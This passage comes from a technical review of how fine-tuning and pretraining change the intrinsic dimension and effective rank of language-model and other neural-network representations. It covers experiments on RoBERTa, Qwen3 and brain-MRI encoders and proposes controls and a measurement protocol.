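The researchers repeated the experiment with Reddit comments from 2022 about the car maker Tesla, which RoBERTa could not have seen in pretraining. The dimension fell on the Reddit comments and stayed almost the same on two sets of dialogues. They also fine-tuned GPT-2-medium, which predicts the next token. Training it on MultiWOZ gave the same pattern as in RoBERTa. Training it on Wikipedia lowered the dimension on Wikipedia but raised it on MultiWOZ and Reddit.

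Mean local dimension also fell when the training task was more specific. TripPy-R, a system built on RoBERTa, tracks what a user wants during a conversation. Over 20 passes through MultiWOZ, its mean local dimension fell and then levelled off after about 25,000 batches, roughly when its accuracy on new dialogues stopped improving. The validation loss had reached its minimum much earlier, after 7,500 batches.

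These estimates describe structure at a very small scale. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 768 coordinates, the estimate rose by more than one dimension, about half the size of the fine-tuning effect. Fine-tuning could therefore lower the local dimension by removing small, irregular differences between similar tokens, without greatly changing how the activations as a whole spread out.

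### Qwen3: a larger fall outside the training domain

Roger and colleagues changed their model's task much more. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to take 512 numbers from a time series and predict the numbers that follow. They rescaled each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sorted the values into 1,024 equally wide bins between $-5$ and 5. They assigned each bin to one of the first tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the model receives a time series as a string of tokens that used to stand for pieces of text.

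The researchers computed effective rank in all 28 layers, on 10,000 windows of time series and 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. The falls reported in the first section were from about 50 to 27 for time series (46%) and from about 165 to 25 for text (85%). The fine-tuned model uses about the same effective number of directions for both kinds of input, while the original model used more than three times as many for text as for time series.

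Roger and colleagues suggest that effective rank rose in the middle layers on time series because fine-tuning reuses circuits there that the model had learned from language. A copy of the model that started from random weights instead lost effective rank in every layer, and its average fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 training steps.

The high starting value probably has a simple cause. Random weights give each bin an arbitrary vector of its own, nearly perpendicular to the others. If the values in the time series follow a normal distribution, they fill the bins about as evenly as

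$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi e}}{10/1024}\approx 423$$

equally common bins would, where the denominator is the width of one bin. That is close to the measured 440. Much of the early fall would then reflect the model learning that neighbouring bins stand for almost the same number. Starting from an untrained network, a large fall in effective rank need not involve the loss of anything useful.

After training, the two models represent the same signal in different ways. The researchers fed both a sine wave that repeats every 64 steps and computed principal components for each model and layer. A representation that contained only the position within the cycle, as a point on a circle, would have all its variance in two components. The table shows the actual shares:

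| Layers | Trained from random weights | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 13 and 18 | 72–73% | 25–41% |
| All 28 | 67–79% | 17–49% |

Both models learned to represent the cycle, but the fine-tuned model's activations were more complicated. This difference depended on the signal. Across five artificial signals at layer 13, the two-component share ranged from 62% to 92% in the model trained from random weights and from 34% to 98% in the fine-tuned model.

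The fine-tuned model learned faster, but by step 4,096 both models had similar errors, so the extra directions did not improve its final forecasts. The models' representations at layer 13 were also similar. For the artificial signals, they scored between 0.855 and 0.988 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scale. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, so two representations can score highly even if one has many more low-variance directions. We would expect these results if fine-tuning left part of the pretrained structure in place because the task did not require removing it.

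The experiment used one language model, one collection of time series and one random seed, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

### Possible reasons for the different results on other text

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | RoBERTa-base | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | MultiWOZ dialogues | time series |
| Training task | fill in hidden tokens, as in pretraining | forecast numbers |
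| Training | 6,250 batches of 8 | up to 10,000 batches of 128 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001 to 0.003 |
| Measure | local TwoNN, last layer | effective rank, average of all layers |
| Change on the training domain | fall of 1.19 standard deviations | 50 to 27 |
| Change on Wikipedia | 0.10 standard deviations | 165 to 25 |

The published results make two of these differences, the choice of layer and the type of model, unlikely explanations. *Less is More* also compared RoBERTa with its fine-tuned version layer by layer. Estimates for the training domain fell in every layer, most strongly in the middle and last ones, while estimates for other text were indistinguishable between the two versions throughout. As for the type of model, Qwen3 predicts the next token and RoBERTa fills in hidden ones, but GPT-2 also predicts the next token and behaved like RoBERTa after training on dialogues.

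**Amount of training.** Counting repeats, Qwen3 was trained on up to 1.28 million windows and RoBERTa on 50,000 examples. Qwen3's learning rate was also at least twice as high. More training could have extended the change to text that the model was no longer trained on. Nobody has tested this by training RoBERTa for longer and measuring it on Wikipedia again. In GPT-2, the dimension of other text rose after training on Wikipedia, which suggests that more training would not simply enlarge a fall too small to notice.

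**Loss of language ability.** RoBERTa still had to predict English words, so its fine-tuning favored retaining most of its knowledge of English, whereas Qwen3's did not. As Qwen3's effective rank on Wikipedia fell, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose. Roger and colleagues interpret the two changes together as catastrophic forgetting.

The rise in perplexity means that the model as a whole became worse at predicting text, but its layers may still hold the information needed to do so. Training also changed the output vectors for 1,024 vocabulary positions so that they stand for numbers, which would raise perplexity even if all the layers had stayed the same. Linear probes for properties such as part of speech or topic, trained on the activations before and after fine-tuning, could test whether the layers lost that information.

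Effective rank is a global measure computed from all the activations, while the local version of TwoNN uses only each token's 128 nearest neighbours. A change in the activations can therefore have a large effect on effective rank and none on the local TwoNN estimate.

Suppose that activations on Wikipedia vary equally along 165 directions, which gives an effective rank of 165. Fine-tuning then moves half of the tokens a long way in one new direction, until that direction holds half of the total variance. The new effective rank is

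$$\exp\big(\tfrac12\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln(2\cdot165)\big)=2\sqrt{165}\approx 26,$$

almost exactly the value for the fine-tuned Qwen3. The distances within each half are the same as before, so the nearest neighbours and the local TwoNN estimates would not change. A single dominant direction could therefore produce the entire fall in Qwen3, and a similar fall in RoBERTa would have gone unnoticed. There is no evidence that this happened in either model. However, it would be easy to check, by computing both measures on both models and looking at the largest eigenvalues.

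**Changed token embeddings.** Before the first layer, a model converts each token to a vector called its embedding. The numerical bins took over the first positions in the vocabulary, which in vocabularies like Qwen's belong to single characters, punctuation marks and some of the most common short words. Ordinary text is full of these tokens. If training makes the embeddings of neighbouring bins similar, because they stand for similar numbers, the vectors for Wikipedia passages become less varied before they reach the first layer. This explanation does not apply to RoBERTa, whose tokens kept their meaning.

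Roger and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 that could help test this. They froze the 28 layers between its embeddings and output vectors, so any change in how this version represents text must come from the embeddings. Their method includes passing Wikipedia passages through it, but they discuss effective ranks only for full fine-tuning. For the frozen version, they report how well it forecasts.

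Another version did the opposite, keeping the original embeddings and changing only the attention layers through low-rank updates, but the researchers did not measure its effective rank on text. Both restricted versions eventually forecast about as well as the fully fine-tuned one, so the task requires neither new embeddings nor large changes in the layers. Comparing their effective ranks on Wikipedia would show how much each kind of change contributes to the fall in rank.

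The difference in measures is the first of the four explanations to check, because it could account for the disagreement even if both models changed in the same way. The other three all arise because Qwen3's new task had little to do with its old one, and the existing runs do not distinguish between them. The RoBERTa result is probably the better guide to fine-tuning on documents about one subject, where the model still predicts text, while the Qwen3 result is more relevant to tasks that give the vocabulary a new meaning.

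### Dimension that falls early and then rises

Classification and question answering are closer to the conditions for neural collapse, so the theory predicts that compression will be clearest there and will increase with training. The intrinsic dimension does not follow this prediction. In another experiment in *Less is More*, BERT learned to assign one of seven emotions to each utterance in a dialogue. The mean local dimension at the last layer fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 during the first pass over the data, then rose to about 8 by the end of training. The validation loss rose sharply after the first pass, a sign of overfitting.

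Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B separately on eight datasets, including multiple-choice questions, news topics and film-review sentiment. Each run used 1,000 examples, 15 passes and low-rank updates to the attention layers. After every pass, they applied TwoNN to the activations at the last token of each prompt, the position from which the model produces its answer. The dimension sometimes fell at first but then generally rose on both the training examples and 5,000 new ones. The later layers changed most.

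These results do not necessarily contradict neural collapse. Suppose the activations for two answers form two tight clusters, with small variation in many directions inside each cluster. Nearly all the variance lies along the line between the clusters, so the participation ratio is close to 1. But the two nearest neighbours of any activation are in its own cluster, so TwoNN measures the dimension of the small variation, however little variance it has. As the clusters separate, the participation ratio can fall while the TwoNN estimate rises. Janapati and Ji reported no variance-based measure, so it is unclear from their data whether this happened.

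Janapati and Ji's results also count against using intrinsic dimension as a general guide to performance. They found no consistent relationship between the two, and in some runs large gains in validation accuracy coincided with a fall in dimension. Earlier, Yin and colleagues (2024) had found that a higher dimension goes with better validation results in question answering, whereas the experiments in *Less is More* suggested that a sustained fall in dimension predicts better performance on new data.

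They then compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model's weights stay the same. Fine-tuned models usually had a lower intrinsic dimension than models given examples in the prompt, and they were more accurate. The lower dimension may not be evidence of compression, because the inputs differed. Each in-context question came with its own random selection of examples, which added variation between prompts that the fine-tuned models never received. The dimension under in-context learning rose with the first few examples and then levelled off or declined, typically after five to ten, so the comparison depends partly on how many examples the prompt contains.

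It is also in doubt whether fine-tuning or in-context learning leads to a higher intrinsic dimension. According to Janapati and Ji, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, where fine-tuning generally led to the higher dimension.

### Brain scans: the same task compresses some models more than others

The experiments so far mostly varied the fine-tuning data. Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026), in *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, also varied the pretraining. They trained four models with the same 12-layer encoder on 58,781 unlabelled brain scans. Two learned to reconstruct missing parts of a scan, one of them with an additional penalty for errors in fine detail. The other two learned to predict an internal representation of the missing parts. One of these also had a penalty, called variance-covariance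 regularisation, that discourages coordinates from having little variance or duplicating one another.

The researchers fine-tuned each model to distinguish healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease and, separately, from people with mild cognitive impairment, which is harder to detect. They then computed effective rank at each layer on scans from people not in the training data.

In the Alzheimer's task, effective rank fell substantially in the middle or later layers of three models. It stayed higher through most of the network in the model with variance-covariance regularisation. In the cognitive impairment task, effective rank fell more gradually, and the model with the fine-detail penalty also kept a broad representation into its later layers. The penalties were part of pretraining, so their effect on the spectrum persisted after pretraining ended. This fits the theory of Anguita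 and colleagues, in which the result of fine-tuning depends on what the pretrained network already used.

Rank did not predict accuracy. The model with the fine-detail penalty compressed strongly in the Alzheimer's task but had the highest AUC, 0.945. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient than to a random healthy person. The model that kept the highest rank had an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.759 for its counterpart without the regularisation.

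The researchers also used the silhouette score to measure how well the two groups separate at the encoder's output. This score compares a scan's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group, and is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. It does not measure the number of dimensions, although tighter groups are easy to describe as compression. For the plain reconstruction model, the score rose from 0.008 before fine-tuning to 0.81 after.

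With two groups, a score of 0.81 means that a scan is on average about a fifth as far from its own group as from the other. If the groups are equal in size and vary similarly in many directions, a rough estimate is that 93% of the variance lies along the line between their means. The participation ratio at the output must then be below 1.2, as neural collapse would predict.

The effective rank that Ergün and colleagues report can remain much higher, because they calculate it from singular values rather than variances. If the remaining 7% of the variance spreads equally over 100 directions, the two versions of effective rank are:

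- calculated from shares of variance: about 1.8
- calculated from shares of the singular values: about 52

The model with variance-covariance regularisation had nearly the same silhouette score after fine-tuning, also 0.81. So its high effective rank through most of the network does not mean it avoided collapse at the output.

### Compression in the last layers of models without narrow fine-tuning

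A low effective rank in a fine-tuned model's last layers does not by itself confirm that fine-tuning compressed them. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows why by comparing the original and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning is broad rather than narrow, but the comparison shows what the layers look like without specialisation.

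For each text, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, then computed effective rank over 1,000 texts from each benchmark. In both versions, effective rank stayed high through the middle layers and fell sharply in the last 20% of layers, and the two curves were almost identical. In OLMo2-13B, the reported values fell from about 0.05 to below 0.01. Effective rank as defined in the first section cannot be smaller than 1, so these values must be on a different scale, but if that scale is the same for all layers, the fall is at least fivefold.

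Instruction tuning did change the last layers in other ways. In the largest OLMo2 model, the CKA between the two versions was above 0.98 for most of the network and dropped to about 0.94 at the end. The average activation barely moved in most layers but shifted by more than 12 units in the last few. Shifting the average does not compress the representations, because it leaves the variance spectrum unchanged.

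Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo2-7B on a narrow task, school mathematics problems. The model reached 37.5% accuracy when they applied low-rank updates to only the second fifth of the layers, counting from the input, and 28% when they spread the updates over all layers. In OLMo2-13B and 32B, the best results also came from updates that left out the first and last fifths. They did not measure effective rank in these runs, so it is unknown whether it rose in the middle layers, as it did when Qwen3 learned to forecast time series.

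## Separating the effect of training from the effect of the input data

Narrow inputs tend to occupy few directions in any model, fine-tuned or not. The original Qwen3-0.6B, for example, had an effective rank of about 165 on Wikipedia passages and about 50 on time series, with the same weights. So if a fine-tuned model has a lower dimension on its own task than a general-purpose model has on Wikipedia, fine-tuning may not be the cause. To attribute the difference to training, a researcher has to know how much of it the inputs would have produced anyway.

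### Limits set by the inputs

A linear layer $h=Ax+b$ turns inputs with covariance $\Sigma_x$ into activations with covariance

$$\Sigma_h=A\Sigma_xA^\top,$$

and the rank of $\Sigma_h$ cannot exceed the rank of $\Sigma_x$. If the inputs vary along five directions, the activations vary along at most five, even in a layer with a thousand coordinates. The soft counts can still rise within this limit, because a layer can enlarge the weaker directions.

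Non-linear layers are subject to a weaker limit. If $k$ continuous numbers determine the input and the network is smooth, those numbers also determine every activation, so the activations' intrinsic dimension cannot exceed $k$. The activations can still span more than $k$ linear directions, because the network can bend a line into a curve. For example, if one number determines the input and each of 100 neurons responds to a different narrow range of it, with almost no overlap, the activations lie on a one-dimensional curve but have a participation ratio of about 99.

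*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) proposes that intrinsic dimension reflects what information the activity encodes, while linear dimension reflects how the network processes it. If so, training can change the linear dimension more freely than the intrinsic one when the inputs are fixed. The smoothness argument is only a guide for text, because tokens are discrete and a few continuous numbers don't determine a passage.

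### The bound from task complexity

In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) worked out how many linear directions a smooth curve or surface can reach in recordings of brain activity. They had surveyed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects, in which 1 to 12 dimensions captured much of the variance of 20 to 993 recorded neurons.

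The argument starts with a single movement that lasts for a time $T$. Neural activity cannot change direction instantly, so moments close together have similar patterns of activity. Let $\rho(s)$ be the correlation between patterns a time $s$ apart. For a long recording with stable statistics, the participation ratio is approximately

$$D\approx\frac{T}{\int\rho(s)^2\,ds}.$$

If $\rho(s)=e^{-s^2/\tau^2}$, the integral is $\tau\sqrt{\pi/2}$, and the participation ratio is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;T/\tau$. This is the maximum that Gao and colleagues give for one movement. The activity takes a time of about $\tau$ to turn to a new direction, and it has only $T/\tau$ such periods.

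For a task with $K$ parameters, such as time and the angle of a reach, the general bound is

$$D\le\min\{M,\ \mathrm{NTC}\},\qquad \mathrm{NTC}=C\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of recorded neurons, $L_k$ is the range of parameter $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is how far that parameter can change while the activity stays similar. NTC stands for neural task complexity. The constant $C$ is $2/\pi$ for two parameters.

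Gao and colleagues tested the bound on two monkeys that reached towards eight targets:

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The participation ratios are far below the numbers of neurons but within a factor of two of the task complexity, so the simplicity of the task explains most of the low dimension. The dimension hardly changed when the researchers discarded up to two thirds of the neurons, but it fell roughly as the bound predicts when they analysed shorter parts of the movement. They conclude that a low dimension is evidence of a constraint in the circuit itself only if it is far below both the number of neurons and the task complexity.

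The bound is not a tautology, because not every system reaches it. A random smooth surface does, but Gao and colleagues describe a fast circuit that stays far below it because it amplifies only a few directions.

The task determines the ranges $L_k$, but the distances $\lambda_k$ depend on the network, so training, including fine-tuning, can lower the bound itself. This probably happened in the copy of Qwen3 trained from random weights, as neighbouring bins came to have similar vectors. If this smoothing changes the dimension, that change is an effect of training, even if the dimension stays close to the bound before and after.

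Text has no obvious list of parameters, but Gao and colleagues also cover the case of $P$ separate stimuli, where dimensionality is at most $P$. Fifty distinct prompts can produce at most 50 activity patterns at the last token, and these span at most 49 dimensions after the mean is subtracted.

Other recordings show that dimension depends on inputs even when the network stays the same. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* found that the activity of the same rat neurons had a higher dimension between stimuli than during them. In *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (2016), the dimension of the response changed systematically with the image's complexity.

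### Limits set by the sample

Even with varied inputs, a small sample can make a representation look low-dimensional. After subtraction of the mean, $N$ activations span at most $N-1$ directions. The participation ratio is too low well before it reaches this limit. Chun and colleagues describe the bias as systematic and propose a corrected estimator. For activations of roughly equal length, a good approximation is

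$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_N}\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}+\frac1N.$$

The $1/N$ term arises because the sum of squared eigenvalues compares every pair of samples, including each sample with itself, which is always a perfect match. This bias can look like compression when the two models are measured with different sample sizes. If both have a true participation ratio of 50, a researcher who uses 10,000 samples for the original model and 50 for the fine-tuned one will measure about 50 and 25. Equal but small samples instead make real differences look smaller, because the bias lowers large values more than small ones. With 50 samples each, true values of 200 and 50 become 40 and 25.

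Counting tokens overstates the size of a sample, because tokens from the same passage are related. The number of separate texts is often a better guide. *Less is More* tested samples of 2,000 to 16,000 text sequences with five random seeds each, and the mean local dimension stabilised as the number of sequences grew.

**Repeated templates.** Suppose a test set combines 10 question templates with 50 countries, for 500 prompts. If the activation at the last token is the sum of one vector for the template and one for the country, the activations vary along at most $9+49=58$ directions. They can vary along up to 499 only if the model combines template and country in a more complicated way than a sum. Repeating prompts adds no new directions. In a left-to-right model, prompts that start with the same words also have identical activations at those words. Duplicate activations are a problem for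 TwoNN as well, because the distance to the nearest neighbour, $r_1$, becomes zero and the ratio $r_2/r_1$ is undefined. *Less is More* therefore removed duplicate activations before sampling tokens.

Sequence length can change the participation ratio even when the model and the kind of text stay the same, because the first token of a sequence can have a very large activation. An attention artefact of this kind led Roger and colleagues to leave out the first position. Suppose that the other activations spread their variance equally over 100 directions, and that the first token's squared distance from their mean is 512 times their total variance. In sequences of 512 tokens, the first token's direction then holds half of the variance, and the participation ratio is about 4. In sequences of 128 tokens, it holds about 80%, and the participation ratio is about 1.6.

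Averaging representations over the tokens of a text removes much of the variation between words and keeps the variation between texts, so the results are not comparable with measurements on single tokens. Using only the last token gives results that differ from both, especially if every prompt ends with the same punctuation mark or request for an answer.

### The two-by-two design

The basic remedy is to measure the original and the fine-tuned model on both general and task inputs. For Qwen3, the four average effective ranks are:

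| | Wikipedia | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 165 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned model | 25 | 27 |

Comparing cells within a row shows the effect of the input on one model, and comparing cells within a column shows the effect of training for one kind of input. The fall from 165 to 27 comes from comparing only two cells, the general-purpose model on text and the specialist on its task, which differ in both training and input.

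One might try to divide this fall between the inputs and the training. Because effective rank is a count, it is natural to compare ratios, which add up on a logarithmic scale. If the inputs change first, their share of the fall is

$$\frac{\ln(165/50)}{\ln(165/27)}\approx0.66.$$

But one can also change the model first, and the result is very different:

| Order | Share of the inputs | Share of training |
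|---|---|---|
| Inputs first: 165 → 50 → 27 | 66% | 34% |
| Model first: 165 → 25 → 27 | −4% | 104% |

In the second row, the share of training exceeds 100% because the rank falls below its final value and then rises slightly.

The two orders disagree because training and inputs interact. Fine-tuning divided the effective rank by 6.6 on Wikipedia but by only 1.85 on time series. These two factors would be equal if the fine-tuned model had an effective rank of 89 on Wikipedia, and both orders would then attribute 66% of the fall to the inputs. With the actual numbers, no fact about the experiment makes one order correct. Averaging the two orders attributes 31% to the inputs and 69% to training, but both the averaging and the logarithmic scale are conventions. With plain differences instead of logarithms, the inputs account for 83% of the fall in one order and −1% in the other.

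Researchers should therefore report all four values. The fall from 50 to 27 concerns how the model represents its new task, and the fall from 165 to 25 concerns how it represents text. In RoBERTa, only the first kind of fall occurred. A single comparison across the diagonal would not distinguish between the two kinds.

#### What counts as the same input

The design assumes that both models receive the same inputs, which is hard to arrange because a time series written as bins is an arbitrary string of ordinary text tokens to the original Qwen3. The value of 50 is valid for those tokens, but it does not show how the original model represents a time series written in ordinary decimals. Roger and colleagues used decimals for the original model when they trained their crosscoder, but they do not report effective ranks for that format. A fifth measurement, on decimals, would show how much the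 format matters.

The choice of tokens alone can have a large effect. In another experiment, Roger and colleagues trained a linear map that turned the original model's activations on 1,920 passages into curves, and matched each curve to the most similar real time series. The curves matched 686 different series with Wikipedia passages and four with random tokens, although the model weights were the same.

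Comparing two models on answers they generate themselves can also mix the effect of training with the effect of the input. Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so a fine-tuned model that gives short, uniform answers also narrows its own input. Running both models on the same fixed text isolates the effect of training. Measurements on their own answers are still useful for describing how the models behave in practice.

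Identical inputs also allow a more precise comparison, because every activation in one model has a counterpart in the other if the two share a tokenizer. *Less is More* sampled the same tokens from both models, so differences in token choice could not explain the fall in RoBERTa.

### Controls for training in general

The two-by-two design can show that training changed the dimension, but not which aspect of training changed it. Narrow data, extra training of any kind, or larger weights could each have caused the change.

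A copy of the model with random weights shows what the architecture and the inputs produce without training. This comparison matters because random networks can also produce low-dimensional activity. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) calculates the participation ratio of networks with random connections. Once the short duration of real recordings is taken into account, the result agrees with data from the motor cortex of monkeys. A reaching movement lasts about a second, and cortical activity stays correlated for about a tenth of a second, so each movement provides only about ten independent samples. With so few samples, many different networks give nearly the same low dimension. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the brain's connections are random, but it shows that low dimension alone is not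 evidence of special organisation.

In a language model, random token vectors can make the dimension of the untrained copy's representations very high, as they did in Qwen3. It therefore helps to include a second copy with the trained token vectors and only the layers randomised.

One control trains the same original model on a broad mixture of data, with the same number of steps, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. If the dimension on the same test inputs falls as much as in the narrow run, narrowness is not the reason. *Less is More* includes a partial version of this control, in which GPT-2 is fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Local dimension fell on the fine-tuning data even though Wikipedia covers many topics, so such a fall is not specific to narrow fine-tuning. The experiment did not match the amount of change between narrow and broad runs, so it leaves open whether narrow data produces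 a larger fall.

One can also **shuffle the labels**, keeping the inputs and the set of answers but assigning the answers at random. The model then trains on the same text in the same format, with no rule to learn. If the dimension still falls by the same amount, the content of the task did not cause the fall. A model that memorises random labels can also approach neural collapse, so the comparison is most informative at equal training accuracy. For prompt-response data, the equivalent is to pair each prompt with a response to another prompt.

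An experiment in *Less is More* separates memorising from learning a rule, though without shuffling labels. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of all possible sums. All the models soon answered almost every training example correctly. The models trained on 10% or 15% of the sums never learned to answer new ones, and their mean local dimension on the training data rose and then stayed roughly level. In the models that learned the rule, the dimension rose at first and then fell, at about the time when accuracy on new sums began to improve. Good performance on the training data was therefore not enough to lower the dimension. The researchers trained these models from scratch, so the same may not hold for fine-tuning.

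### Matching the size of the weight change

A narrow fine-tuning run may change the weights more than a broad run, or change some layers more than others. A difference in dimension could then reflect how much the weights changed, regardless of the data. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) controls for this when testing the common observation that fine-tuning changes later layers the most.

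Billa measured how much fine-tuning changed the activations at seven depths in 15 models, using a fixed set of 290 inputs. The measure was Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after the activations from before and after fine-tuning are given the same mean and total size and one set is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. In 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, a line fitted to the seven distances had a positive slope, meaning that the change tended to increase towards the output.

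Later layers are closer to the loss and often receive larger updates, which could produce this pattern without any difference in what the layers represent. In the control, Billa rescaled the update of every layer after each training step so that

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}=0.001$$

for every layer $\ell$. The direction of each update stayed the same. The slopes for training on next-token prediction were:

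| Model | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

With equal step sizes, the pattern disappeared in Pythia, so unequal steps probably produced it there, but it became stronger in OPT and GPT-2. Billa links this difference to layer design, since the attention and feed-forward parts run one after the other in OPT and GPT-2 but in parallel in Pythia and CodeGen. The distinction did not persist in larger models, where the slope with equal steps was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B.

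These experiments measured change rather than dimension, but they are also relevant to compression. If compression is strongest in the last layers, as neural collapse would predict, larger updates there could explain it instead. Measuring only the last layer can also exaggerate the overall effect. By a second measure, based on CKA, the last measured depth accounted for 98 to 100% of the total change in OPT and GPT-2, and about 41% in BERT-base.

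Billa's method equalises step sizes across layers. Comparing a narrow run with a broad one also requires the total change from the original weights to match, which equal steps do not guarantee. A thousand steps of 0.1% add up to a change of 100% of the original weights' size if they all point the same way, but only about 3% if they are mutually perpendicular. A simple solution is to save many checkpoints from both runs and compare those whose relative changes in each layer match most closely.

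Weight changes of equal size can still affect the model's behaviour by different amounts. Billa notes that a control based on functional impact would be better but would need more computation. The rescaling can also introduce artefacts. For some training objectives, the early layers had almost no gradient, and enlarging their updates to the required size mostly added noise.

### Directions, seeds and behaviour

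Two models can have the same dimension and use different directions, which none of the controls so far would detect. To test this, let the columns of $U$ be the first $k$ principal components of the original model on a given set of inputs, and let $\Sigma^{\text{ft}}$ be the covariance of the fine-tuned model's activations on the same inputs. The share of the fine-tuned model's variance that lies in the original directions is

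$$s=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(U^\top\Sigma^{\text{ft}}U)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{\text{ft}})}.$$

Suppose that the original model uses 100 directions equally and the fine-tuned model uses 10. If the 10 are among the original 100, $s$ is 1 and fine-tuning has kept a subset of the original directions. If the 10 are all orthogonal to the original 100, $s$ is 0 and fine-tuning has replaced the representation with a smaller one. For comparison, 100 random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions would contain about 10% of the variance on average. The projection doesn't show which of the original directions carry the variance, so it can supplement the dimension but not replace it.

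Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman also found orientation useful because, in their random networks, the overlap between the directions of activity under two different inputs could be more sensitive to the network's structure than the dimension of the activity was.

Results vary randomly with the choice of test texts, the order of the training data and the initial values of any new weights, so researchers need to repeat the training as well as the sampling. In the experiments with modular addition, the dimension began to fall at very different times across five training seeds, so a comparison at one fixed step could have shown almost any difference. Even repeated fine-tuning of one pretrained model does not show that the result holds for others, as the contrast between OPT and Pythia illustrates.

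The last control tests whether the lost or remaining directions matter for behaviour, which the spectrum alone cannot show. One replaces the activation's position along the chosen directions with its average,

$$h'=h-UU^\top(h-\bar h),$$

and lets the model continue from there. If a direction lost most of its variance in fine-tuning, its removal from the original model shows whether that model needed it for text or for the new task. Its removal from the fine-tuned model shows whether the faint remainder is still in use.

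The comparison should include also removing random directions that hold the same amount of variance. Removing any large component moves the activations far from their usual values and can disrupt later layers, even if the component carried little information. A removal that has no effect is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

### A short protocol

1. State the measure, layers, token positions and test inputs before training.
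2. Match the general and task inputs in number of texts and sequence length. Remove duplicates and vary the templates.
3. Measure both models on both sets, with the same tokens in each model. Report all four values and the largest eigenvalues.
4. Repeat the measurement with half of the texts. If the values change much, collect more texts or correct for the bias.
5. Train a control on broad data from the same original model, and compare checkpoints with similar weight changes. For a task with labels, add a run with shuffled labels.
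6. Measure an untrained network on the same inputs.
7. Repeat the narrow and broad runs with at least three training seeds, and estimate the uncertainty from whole texts, not single tokens.
8. Project the fine-tuned activations onto the original components, then remove the directions that changed most and test both models on text and on the task.

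## Measurements on general-purpose language models

Broad training can also compress a language model's representations. In the models that researchers have followed through pretraining, the effective rank of the representations falls, rises and falls again. In a finished model, their dimension varies greatly from layer to layer. Interpreting a low dimension in a fine-tuned model therefore requires knowing the original model's dimension at the same layer.

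### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues studied published checkpoints from many stages of pretraining for two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a dataset of web text, through the model. They took the last layer's activation at the last token of each sequence, then computed the effective rank and the power-law exponent of the spectrum.

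Effective rank went through three phases while the training loss fell almost steadily. At the start, while the learning rate was still increasing, the activations collapsed onto a few directions. The models wrote repetitive text at this stage. For example, an OLMo-2-7B checkpoint from step 1,000 continued one prompt by repeating the word "dark". Effective rank then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase. It fell again in the "compression-seeking" phase, as the variance concentrated in the leading components.

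The same three-phase pattern appeared in intermediate layers, on other text datasets, and with different numbers and lengths of input sequences. More phases may follow, since the later checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B show signs of further expansion and compression.

The researchers related these phases to what the models learn by comparing Pythia's predictions with those of an "∞-gram" model. This model finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the training corpus and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA questions, the matching stretch was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases, so agreement with the ∞-gram model mostly reflects knowledge of short phrases. This agreement rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression, while accuracy on TriviaQA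 improved mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during the expansion and longer-range dependencies during the compression.

Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank in all six models tested, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. This is weak evidence that compression improves a model, because accuracy rises for most of training and so correlates with anything that moves steadily in one direction. The coefficient also depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase of training. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

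### A toy model with skewed token frequencies

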